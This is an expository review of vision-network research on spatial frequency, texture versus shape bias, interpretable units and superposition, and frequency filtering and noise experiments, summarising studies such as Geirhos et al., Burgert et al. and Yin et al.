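# Human-interpretable concepts and frequency-sensitive features in vision networks

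## Spatial frequency, texture and the parts of a vision network

A vision network is a computer program that takes the pixels of an image and computes something from them, most often a guess at what the image shows. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the program until its answers on example images are mostly right. In the process, the program learns to compute many intermediate quantities that no one specified. Some correspond to things a person can name, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a dog's head. Others correspond to properties that people seldom put into words, such as how fine the detail is at some spot, or whether fine detail gives way to a smooth area on one side.

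Research on these quantities draws on signal processing, the psychology of human vision and machine learning. Words such as "feature", "texture" and "neuron" appear in all three fields but do not always mean the same thing.

### Spatial frequency and filtering

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness or colour varies across an image. For example, an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for vision networks, might contain stripes that fade from light to dark and back every 8 pixels. The pattern repeats 224 / 8 = 28 times from left to right, so its frequency is 28 cycles per image, or 1/8 of a cycle per pixel. Stripes can repeat at most once every 2 pixels, one light and one dark, or 112 cycles per image. Lecture slides from Brown University (2019) give the general rule that the maximum frequency, called the Nyquist frequency, is half the sampling rate.

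Researchers often divide the range below that ceiling into octaves, each a doubling of frequency. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023), for instance, uses seven octave-wide bands centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image.

A photograph contains many frequencies at once, and the Fourier transform separates them. *Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) describes the transform as splitting an image into a weighted sum of smooth waves, which for a digital image is a change of basis. Adding the waves back together recovers the original pixels. Each wave has an orientation, a frequency, an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). The textbook chapter *Advanced Image Representation* notes that an image can become unrecognisable without its phase information.

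Filtering multiplies each wave's amplitude by a factor that depends on its frequency, then adds the waves back together to form a picture. A low-pass filter keeps the low-frequency waves, which leaves broad patches of light, dark and colour. In a filtered photo of a cat, the rough shape is still visible but the whiskers are gone. A high-pass filter keeps the high-frequency waves, so whiskers, outlines and grain appear on an even grey. After high-pass filtering, a large white wall and a large black one look almost the same except along their borders.

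The amplitudes describe the image as a whole and don't show where anything is. Rotating a photograph with a sharp bird on the left and a blurred hedge on the right by 180 degrees moves the bird to the right but leaves every amplitude unchanged. A section on *Fourier Image Analysis* in a signal-processing textbook warns readers not to expect the transform to help them understand the information in images.

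Studying a frequency transition, a place where fine detail meets coarse or blurred content, therefore requires a local measure, such as wavelets. Wavelets are short bursts of wave, each with its own position, size and orientation. Wang and Simoncelli (2003), in *Local Phase Coherence and the Perception of Blur*, call them the most basic model of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mammals.

### Edges, blur and texture

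High frequency, sharpness and texture are different properties. A plain border between a black area and a white one contains waves up to the finest the image can hold, with amplitudes that fall in proportion to 1/frequency. The border is not a texture, because nothing in it repeats. Textures can also be coarse, like the ripples on a sand dune. A low-pass filter softens the border and removes the texture of fine fabric, but leaves the dune's ripples mostly unchanged.

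Blurring removes high frequencies, but a picture with weak high frequencies isn't necessarily blurred. Wang and Simoncelli point out that a photograph with few edges also has weak high frequencies and still looks sharp. They propose using phase to detect blur instead. Around a sharp edge, waves of different sizes line up in a regular way, so the phases at two coarse scales predict the phase at the next finer one. The prediction worked well in 1,000 sharp photographs, best where features were strong, and blurring made it worse. They left open whether human vision uses this cue or compares the strengths of coarse and fine filters. In a vision network, a part that responds to "low frequency" may respond to either a clear sky in perfect focus or a badly defocused hedge, because both lack fine detail.

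A texture is a repeated or statistically uniform surface pattern. Two photographs of gravel can show the same texture even though they differ at almost every pixel, so the review *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* says textures are better defined formally as ensembles. People see gravel, but not a single stone, as a texture, and *Textures vs Non-Textures* (Kurosawa, Orima and colleagues, 2021) investigated how people make this distinction. The study used an older model that summarises an image by its statistics (the power in each frequency band, and correlations between neighbouring positions, orientations and scales) and builds a new image with the same statistics. Eight observers, three of them members of the research team, sorted 500 natural images into textures and non-textures. In a separate task, they judged whether each rebuilt image resembled its original. The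 two sets of judgements correlated at 0.92, which means people tended to call an image a texture when its statistics were enough to reproduce its look.

The same experiment shows that frequency content largely predicts what people call a texture, even though the definition of texture does not mention frequency. A classifier that used six of the statistics agreed with the observers on 91 percent of the images. One that used only the power, skew and kurtosis within frequency bands, and so no correlations between places, agreed on 88 percent.

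### How the networks work

A convolutional network is a stack of layers. Its input is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window over the grid, say 3 by 3 positions, and at each stop multiplies the numbers inside by a set of weights and adds up the results. A simple rule, usually turning negative totals into zero, then gives the activation at that position. Because the weights are the same at every stop, the activations form a map, called a channel, of how strongly one pattern occurs at each place. A layer has dozens or hundreds of channels, and the next layer slides its own windows over all of them together.

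The receptive field of an activation is the part of the image that can affect it. Two 3-by-3 layers in a row give a receptive field of 5 by 5 pixels. Many networks also have pooling layers, which shrink the grid by replacing each small block of a map with its largest or average value. With 2-by-2 pooling between the two layers, the receptive field grows to 8 by 8. Deeper layers can therefore respond to larger patterns, but pooling makes their maps coarser. A coarse map can still carry information about fine detail. For example, a 28-by-28 grid is too small to draw stripes at 112 cycles per image, but a channel on that grid can be active wherever such stripes occur.

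Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of several hundred numbers. A 224-pixel square image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. In every layer, a step called attention uses the patches' contents to compute a weight for each pair, then adds to each patch's list a weighted sum of information from the others. Another step then transforms each list separately. Any patch can affect any other from the first layer onwards, whereas a convolutional network widens its receptive fields gradually. Each position in the list corresponds roughly to a channel in a convolutional network.

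Several names recur in this research. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs whose most-used version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output. InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, is a convolutional network whose blocks apply windows of several sizes in parallel. CLIP, from OpenAI, is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures from the web to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. DINO, from Meta, is a method for training a vision network without labels by making its outputs agree for different crops of the same image.

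The early layers of InceptionV1 matter most for frequency transitions. The first five convolutional stages are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, with 1,056 channels in total. Short lines, tiny curves and simple textures appear in conv2d2. The next stage, mixed3a, has 256 channels on a 28-by-28 grid and contains high-low frequency detectors, each of which responds to frequency transitions whose fine side faces a particular direction. Object boundary detectors appear in mixed3b.

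Channels also allow a definition of texture from inside a network. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), by Gatys and colleagues, starts from the premise that a texture is the same everywhere, so a description of it should ignore position. For each pair of channels i and j in a layer, the method multiplies their activations at every position m and adds up the products:

G_ij = Σ_m F_im F_jm

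The Gram matrix is a table with an entry for each pair of channels. If one channel responds to green and another to thin upright lines, their entry is large for a lawn, wherever the grass is in the picture. Shuffling the positions in the same way for every channel leaves the matrix unchanged. To make a new sample of a texture, the method starts from random pixels and alters them until the image's Gram matrices match those of the original.

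Gram matrices sort textures only partly the way people do, even when the results look convincing. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices in twelve networks for 5,640 images that people had divided into 47 classes such as "striped" and "bumpy", then grouped the images by similarity. In the best layers, these groups shared about 2.7 bits of information with the human classes, compared with about 5.5 for perfect agreement. Networks that better matched primate brains and human behaviour on object recognition did no better (the correlation was −0.13). With only twelve networks, a correlation must be nearly 0.6 in size to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest link. Automatic grouping may also miss information that a trained classifier would recover.

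### Units, features, concepts and labels

A unit is one channel of a layer; many papers call it a neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or direction responds to. In *Zoom In*, an essay that opened a series of close studies of InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat directions as the general case and single units as the simplest example. A concept is a feature, or a set of example images, that a person can recognise and describe. A label is a short verbal description of a feature.

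High-low frequency detectors at first confused Olah and colleagues because the units responded consistently but didn't match a familiar concept. The opposite problem is accepting a familiar concept too quickly. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs, so "dog" would seem a good label for both.

Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether the three share something subtle and concluded that they do not, because images generated to activate the unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which makes it very hard to interpret.

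The leading explanation is superposition: a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles, but for a vast number that are nearly so when n is large. Suppose feature i is present with strength x_i and has direction d_i, a vector of length 1. The layer's activations are then the sum of all the x_i d_i, and projecting them onto d_j gives

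x_j + Σ_{i≠j} x_i (d_i · d_j)

The second term is interference from the other features. It stays small if the directions are nearly at right angles and few features are present at once. Two numbers can even represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, its projections onto the other two directions are minus half its strength, and setting negative values to zero removes them. When two are present together, interference halves the reading for each.

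InceptionV1 has an example that fits this account. Olah and colleagues found a unit in layer mixed4c that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so mixing the two features does little harm to the network's performance.

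Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, though. Two units can represent two features so that one feature raises both units and the other raises the first and lowers the second. Each unit then responds to both features, but there are no more features than units, and rotating the axes separates the features perfectly. Neel Nanda's glossary of interpretability, quoted in the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, draws this distinction.

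Researchers also need to test how misleading single units are. Many have turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that one class of ordinary neurons in language models is as sparse a basis as the directions from sparse autoencoders. Vision networks may differ, but the result is a reason to keep examining units as well as directions.

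### Existence, use and naming

Researchers who study frequency-sensitive features need to find out which features exist in a network, which of them its decisions depend on, and whether the labels people give them are correct.

A network can contain a feature that has no effect on its answers. For example, a unit may respond reliably to blurred backgrounds, but deleting it may change no answers because later layers give it tiny weights or because a dozen other units carry the same information. When Olah and colleagues argued that certain units detect curves, they treated the units' responses to images and how later layers use those responses as separate pieces of evidence.

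A decision can also depend on a feature that nobody has identified. Subramanian and colleagues added noise to photographs in one frequency band at a time and measured how strong the noise had to be to reduce the accuracy of people or networks to 50 percent. If weak noise around 56 cycles per image is enough, recognition depends on information in that band. The outline of a wing, the fur of a bear and the keys of a keyboard all have energy there, so the measurement does not show which of these features recognition depends on.

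A unit's label can be wrong even when the unit responds to a real feature and the network's decisions depend on that feature. Suppose a unit responds to fine detail on the left and smoothness on the right, and someone who looks at its most activating photographs labels it "animal in front of a blurred lawn". The label may predict the unit's activity quite well on ImageNet, which contains many animals. But an artificial image with thin stripes on the left, plain grey on the right and no animal would also activate the unit, showing that the label is wrong.

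## Experiments that set shape against texture or remove one of them

A photograph of a cat gives a network at least two kinds of evidence, the animal's shape and the texture of its fur. Both suggest "cat", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. Some researchers have tried to separate them by building images whose shape and texture belong to different categories and seeing which category the network picks. Others damage the shape or the texture in ordinary photographs and measure how far accuracy falls. For the convolutional networks of the 2010s, the two methods have led to opposite conclusions.

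### Cue-conflict images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, challenged the common view that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They first tested networks and people on silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse, but this may only be because they were trained on photographs and had never seen such images. The team therefore wanted images that still looked roughly natural.

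They used style transfer, which alters an image until its Gram matrices match those of a texture photograph while its content stays close to that of an object photograph. One result has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The sources were 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, from 16 categories such as bear, bottle and car. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so a "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. They produced 1,280 images. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, and in the other 1,200 they came from different ones.

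The score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Other answers drop out. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9 percent. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scored 42.9 percent, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2.

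Two control experiments matter for the later dispute. In one, ten other people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shapes and click on the textures. In the other, the team filled silhouettes with a texture and left the background white. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than before.

### Recognition from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify images without access to whole shapes. They replaced many of the 3-by-3 windows in ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 windows, so that each final activation depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The resulting network, a BagNet, scores every patch for every class and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches are. An image of five unconnected wheels would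 therefore give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

With 17-pixel patches, the BagNet's top five guesses included the correct class for 80.5 percent of ImageNet images, the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, it reached 87.6 percent, compared with 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge also scrambled images by resynthesising them from their Gram matrices. An ordinary VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent on the scrambled images, although people find many of them hard to recognise. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts of an image than VGG-16 did.

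These results show that local features are enough to classify most ImageNet images, but local features can be shapes as well as textures. The BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, whose shape fits inside a 33-pixel patch, and tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

Geirhos and colleagues then made Stylized-ImageNet, a dataset on which local features fail. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 70.0 percent on ImageNet, but 10.0 percent when trained and tested on the new set. A full ResNet-50 reached 79.0 percent on the new set, and training on it raised the network's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent. The same architecture can therefore be biased towards texture or shape, depending on its training images. Training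 on the stylised images also made the network more robust to almost every distortion tested except blur, perhaps because paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail and the network came to depend on sharp edges.

### Effects of training and augmentation

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause of texture bias in ordinary training. One possible cause was random cropping, a standard step that shows the network a different part of each photograph every time, sometimes as little as 8 percent of it. A small crop of an animal usually keeps the texture of its fur but loses its outline. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 percent.

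Combining changes to the images' appearance had a larger effect. The team distorted colours, blurred the images, added noise and required crops to cover at least 64 percent of the photograph. This raised shape bias to 48.7 percent, and stronger, longer training raised it to 62.2 percent. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent. But across 16 architectures trained the same way, more accurate networks had higher shape bias. The relationship between shape bias and accuracy therefore depends on what the experimenter varies.

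The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered versions of the same image, gave a shape bias of 37.0 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for ordinary training with labels and the same alterations. Replacing convolution with local attention also made little difference.

Hermann and colleagues also checked whether texture-biased networks lack information about shape. They froze trained networks and fitted simple classifiers to the activations for cue-conflict images. Using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classifier identified the shape category of 77.9 percent of the images and the texture category of 65.6 percent. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2 percent for shape and 80.9 percent for texture. Both networks contained shape information, but some of it was lost between the last convolutional layer and the output.

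### Objections to cue conflict

A choice between conflicting cues does not show how much a network relies on either one. Suppose a network adds up evidence, and on a photograph of a cat the fur contributes 3 points to "cat", the outline contributes 2 and no other class gets more than 1. If elephant skin likewise contributes 3 points to "elephant", the network will classify every cat with elephant skin as an elephant, and its shape bias will be zero. But if someone removes the fur from an ordinary photograph, the outline's 2 points are still enough for "cat" to win, so the network doesn't rely on texture when the cues agree.

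Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make this distinction and raise three objections to the design of the original experiment:

- Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour along with texture, so an answer that matches the "texture" may come from something else.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks pool evidence over the whole image, which gives the texture category an advantage.
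- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The control experiments of Geirhos and colleagues bear on two of these objections. The networks' texture bias weakened when texture filled only the silhouette, which supports the objection about the background, although these images also lost the contours inside the object. People still favoured shape when told to choose texture, which suggests that the icons were not the main cause of their shape bias. This control can't rule the icons out, because they were on the screen there too. The objection about contours is partly a disagreement over what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, and explicitly allow small shapes within it, as in the crowd of bottles.

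Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the images are hard to read. When 88 people were asked to name either the shape or the texture category, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape correctly in 4 percent of the images and the texture in 21 percent on average. The shape-bias formula doesn't reflect such failures, because a network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80 and 20 percent.

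Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images and scores each on its own. If the correct class is in place r_i of the network's ranking for image i, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

so a first place counts 1 and a second place 1/2. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, almost exactly balanced, against 0.77 on cue conflict. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

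The shape images come from ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the texture images from ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral. Different categories could move the result to either side of 0.5, so the balance point deserves some caution. Kim and colleagues also validate the test partly by checking whether its results match the effects they expect from particular training methods, which is weak support if those expectations are wrong.

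### Removing shape or texture

Burgert and colleagues directly measured how much networks rely on shape, texture and colour. They collected 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and chose most of them because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. They used each photograph in its original form and in four altered versions. To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths grain but mostly preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

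Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from an alphabetical grid of category names without icons, and could click "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if it assigned more than half of the total probability to the right category.

The table shows accuracy under each alteration as a percentage of accuracy on the original images, for people and some of the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested. "ResNet50-sota" has the same architecture as "ResNet50-standard" but a modern training recipe. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and this version of CLIP is a vision transformer.

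| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50-standard | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50-sota | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ResNet50-standard kept 80 percent of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28 percent when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The gap between the two versions of ResNet-50 shows that training can greatly change this reliance. An elaborate training recipe doesn't always do so, since EfficientNet also had one and did worse than ResNet50-standard when local shape was disrupted. Overall, CLIP's results were closest to people's.

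### How much each alteration removes

Comparing 80 percent with 28 is valid only if the filter and the 6-by-6 shuffle do similar amounts of damage. If the 3-by-3 shuffle were used instead, ResNet50-standard would seem to rely on shape and texture about equally (83 and 80 percent).

The filter leaves a good deal of texture in the image. At almost the same setting, it cut the share of the image's energy in high frequencies (above 11 cycles per image, or waves shorter than about 20 pixels) to 49 percent of its original value. The 80 percent may therefore partly reflect the remaining texture.

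The shuffle disrupts local features as well as the arrangement of an object's parts. A 6-by-6 grid on a 224-pixel image gives patches about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window, the size that the largest BagNet uses, fits inside such a patch in only 5 × 5 of roughly 37 × 37 possible positions, or under 2 percent. All other windows contain pieces of two or more patches. The shuffle would alter nearly every window this BagNet uses, even though the model has no access to the arrangement of an object's parts. A large loss under this test can therefore come from damage to small contours, to coarse textures, or to both.

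The seams also add edges that were not in the photograph. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams from a shuffled image onto the intact one. With an 8-by-8 grid, the seams alone reduced ResNet50-standard to 54 percent, and the full shuffle reduced it to 7, so the seams could account for about half of the loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91 percent with the seams alone and 35 with the full shuffle, so modern networks may owe some of their advantage to tolerating artificial lines. They acknowledge that shuffling resembles some modern training methods, such as Cutout, which blanks out part of an image. They also note that their alterations reduce features without eliminating them, that shape and texture can't be fully isolated, and that brief exposures with 16 possible answers capture only part of human vision.

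A different pair of alterations gives nearly the opposite result. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) removed texture with a long diffusion process that spreads colour along edges but not across them. To remove shape, they divided each image into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same image. The cells average about 40 pixels across, close to the 37-pixel patches of Burgert and colleagues. A 101-layer ResNet correctly classified 98.9 percent of the original images, 84.8 percent of the images without shape, and 32.6 percent of the images without texture.

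The two studies used different networks, training and scoring rules, so the size of their disagreement is hard to interpret. But thousands of diffusion steps remove far more texture than one pass of a bilateral filter, and that difference alone could reverse the order. Across 43 networks, the shape bias that Heinert and colleagues computed from these accuracies correlated strongly with the cue-conflict score. Their formula divides each accuracy by its average over all the networks, so it ranks networks against each other and can't show whether networks in general depend more on shape or on texture.

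Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the damage on a common scale. They described each image by wavelet measurements in 21 regions and found the combinations of these that best separate 16 categories of unaltered photographs. The ratio J divides the spread between categories by the spread within them, and the index of damage is

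SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as easy to tell apart as in the unaltered images. The team reduced texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by warping the images smoothly, which avoids seams. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy to blur than to warping, which the team takes as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

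This reply identifies a gap in the earlier comparison but doesn't settle the question. Blur softens outlines as well as texture, which is why Burgert and colleagues preferred the bilateral filter for their main test. Jiang and colleagues also changed both alterations when they introduced the new scale, so the matching may not have caused the reversal. They fitted up to 512 components to 800 images and measured J_clean on the same images. That probably exaggerates how separate the categories were in the unaltered images, and the index may partly measure how far an alteration moves an image from its original position.

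Some of the dispute would remain even with perfectly matched damage, because the studies define shape and texture differently. Burgert and colleagues count repeated patterns and fine surface detail as texture, and the contours of parts as local shape. The keys of a keyboard fit both definitions, since they form a repeated pattern and each key has a contour. All these results are compatible with standard ImageNet networks relying heavily on features up to a few dozen pixels across, including both contours and textures.

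### Photographs, medical images and aerial images

The 16 broad categories may understate the importance of texture even for photographs, because telling apart breeds of dog probably takes more surface detail than telling a dog from a car. The 800 photographs in the main test were also unusually easy. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was 62 percent with reduced texture and 24 percent with disrupted local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88 percent of the classes. Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebras, corn, spiders' webs and stone walls, which all have strong repeated patterns.

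The team also trained ResNet-50 in the same way on five datasets from each of three fields: everyday photographs, medical images and remote sensing. For photographs, disrupting shape again reduced performance the most. For medical images, removing colour caused a substantial drop on most datasets, while suppressing texture with the bilateral filter caused a moderate drop on tissue slides and blood cells but little on images of retinas and skin. In remote sensing, the filter caused large drops on all five datasets. Burgert and colleagues attribute these to classes such as fields and residential areas, which consist of repeated patterns.

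The team used only ImageNet photographs to check what the filter removes. In an aerial image, a house may be a few pixels wide, so a filter that only smooths a dog's fur in a photograph could blur the house's outline. Some of the apparent reliance on texture in remote sensing could therefore be reliance on small shapes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20 percent less accuracy on the remote-sensing datasets when texture or colour was missing than networks without this pretraining.

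### Vision-language models

Vision-language models connect a vision network to a language model that answers questions about the image. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models from 2023 and early 2024 on the cue-conflict images. In one task, the models chose a category from a lettered list. In the other, they wrote a short caption, which another program assigned to a category. Shape bias averaged 61.6 percent with the list and 63.9 percent with captions, compared with 22 percent for ResNet-50 and 96 percent for people.

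Most of the models had a higher shape bias than one version of CLIP, a common encoder that scored roughly 60 percent, and Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that adding language tends to make decisions more shape-based. Their comparison of 11 models with the encoders those models use supports this less, because shape bias was higher than the encoder's in five models and lower in six. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and they ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher. The high scores may come more from CLIP-style encoders than from the language models attached to them.

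Changing only the wording of the prompt could still move shape bias as low as 49 percent and as high as 72 percent, with little effect on accuracy. Prompts that asked for texture often shifted the bias more than prompts that asked for shape. The encoder's weights stay the same whatever the prompt, so its output must contain evidence of both cues. The model can therefore report either the cat's outline or the elephant's skin, depending partly on the wording of the question.

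## Experiments that filter or disturb chosen spatial frequencies

Blur weakens both fine texture and sharp contours, which is one reason the dispute over shape and texture is hard to settle. Some researchers instead measure which spatial frequencies a network depends on. They can remove or disturb a band of frequencies exactly, without having to decide what counts as a texture.

### Removing a band or adding noise to it

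One method removes some of the waves from an image and measures accuracy on what is left. If F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ its inverse and M a mask with a 0 or 1 for each wave, then

x_filtered = F⁻¹(M · F(x))

In a low-pass mask, M(u, v) = 1 where √(u² + v²) ≤ r and 0 elsewhere, where u and v are the numbers of cycles across and down the image. Swapping the zeros and ones gives a high-pass mask, and the two filtered images add up to the original. A mask with a ring of zeros and ones elsewhere removes a single frequency band.

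Filtering only the test images shows whether a trained network depends on the removed frequency band. Filtering the training images as well shows whether the remaining bands contain enough information to learn the task. The results can differ because a network that has never seen a blurred image may fail on one, even if a network trained on blurred images would learn the task easily.

The other method keeps every band of the image and adds noise to one of them. This noise can cause errors even in a band the network doesn't need. For example, fine noise might activate units for fur and push the answer towards an animal, although removing the same band would have changed nothing. Removing a band can have little effect even if the network uses it, because a sharp edge has energy at many frequencies and remains visible in the other bands.

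The two methods sometimes give similar results. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies both to models that take images and text. In two models from one family, noise and removal both did the most harm near the frequencies where the model was most sensitive to contrast. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods give different results in people.

### High frequencies in small images

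Much of the early work used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes. The images are 32 pixels wide, so the finest stripes they can hold have 16 cycles per image. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split test images into low- and high-frequency parts at r = 12 and gave both parts to an 18-layer ResNet. They show eight images for which the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original to a person, but the network misclassifies it. The network correctly classifies the high-frequency part, although people can barely see anything in it. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks use correlations between fine detail and class, and that this helps explain adversarial examples, which are images with tiny deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

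Eight selected images show that this can happen but not how often. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) applied low-pass filters to the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 after four kinds of training. Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the network. "Low-frequency penalty" means training penalised sensitivity to frequencies above about a third of the maximum.

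| Training | Unfiltered | r = 11 | r = 7 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 78.1 | 24.9 | 18.6 |
| Gaussian noise added | 94.5 | 84.4 | 32.4 | 19.5 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 67.5 |
| Low-frequency penalty | 87.1 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 78.3 |

The standard network depends heavily on fine detail, but the task doesn't require it. With the penalty, the same architecture still reached 78.3 percent accuracy on images with nearly all fine detail removed, though its accuracy on unfiltered images was about 8 points lower than the standard network's.

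It is harder to tell how useful fine detail is by itself. When Wang and colleagues trained networks only on the high-frequency parts of images, the networks fitted their training images but scored just 9 to 20 percent on ordinary test images, where guessing would score 10 percent. Networks trained on the low-frequency parts scored 62 to 77 percent. Wang and colleagues concluded that low frequencies generalise better. But the test images also contained strong low frequencies, which were absent from the high-frequency networks' training images, so unfamiliar input may have caused much of the failure.

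*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, one network reached over 50 percent accuracy on high-pass images that are nearly invisible without added contrast. Another reached over 30 percent on low-pass images that look like blobs of colour. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1 percent, so both ends of the spectrum contain a great deal of information about the class.

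### Noise and training

Yin and colleagues also added one wave at a time to test images. If U_ij is the wave with i cycles in one direction and j in the other, scaled to unit size, the altered image is

X + s · v · U_ij

where v is the strength and s is randomly +1 or −1. Repeating the test for every wave gives a heat map of error rates. A CIFAR-10 network with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise, or with adversarial examples, greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest.

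This helps explain why training that protects a network against one kind of damage can make it more vulnerable to another. Fog and loss of contrast mostly change low frequencies. Adversarial training, which helps against noise and many kinds of blur, lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 percent on images with severe loss of contrast.

Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness, though. Yin and colleagues made artificial noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a network on images containing it. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent. This is likely because fog's spatial structure depends on how its waves line up, and noise with random phases lacks that structure.

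### Definitions of "high"

The boundary between low and high frequency varies widely between studies. A wave with 50 cycles across a 224-pixel image is high-frequency by the 11-cycle cutoff that Burgert and colleagues used to check their texture filter. It is medium-frequency in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), which places the middle band between 25 and 80 percent of the maximum frequency. It is low-frequency by the cutoff that Wang and colleagues set at 12 cycles in 32 pixels, which corresponds to 84 cycles in 224.

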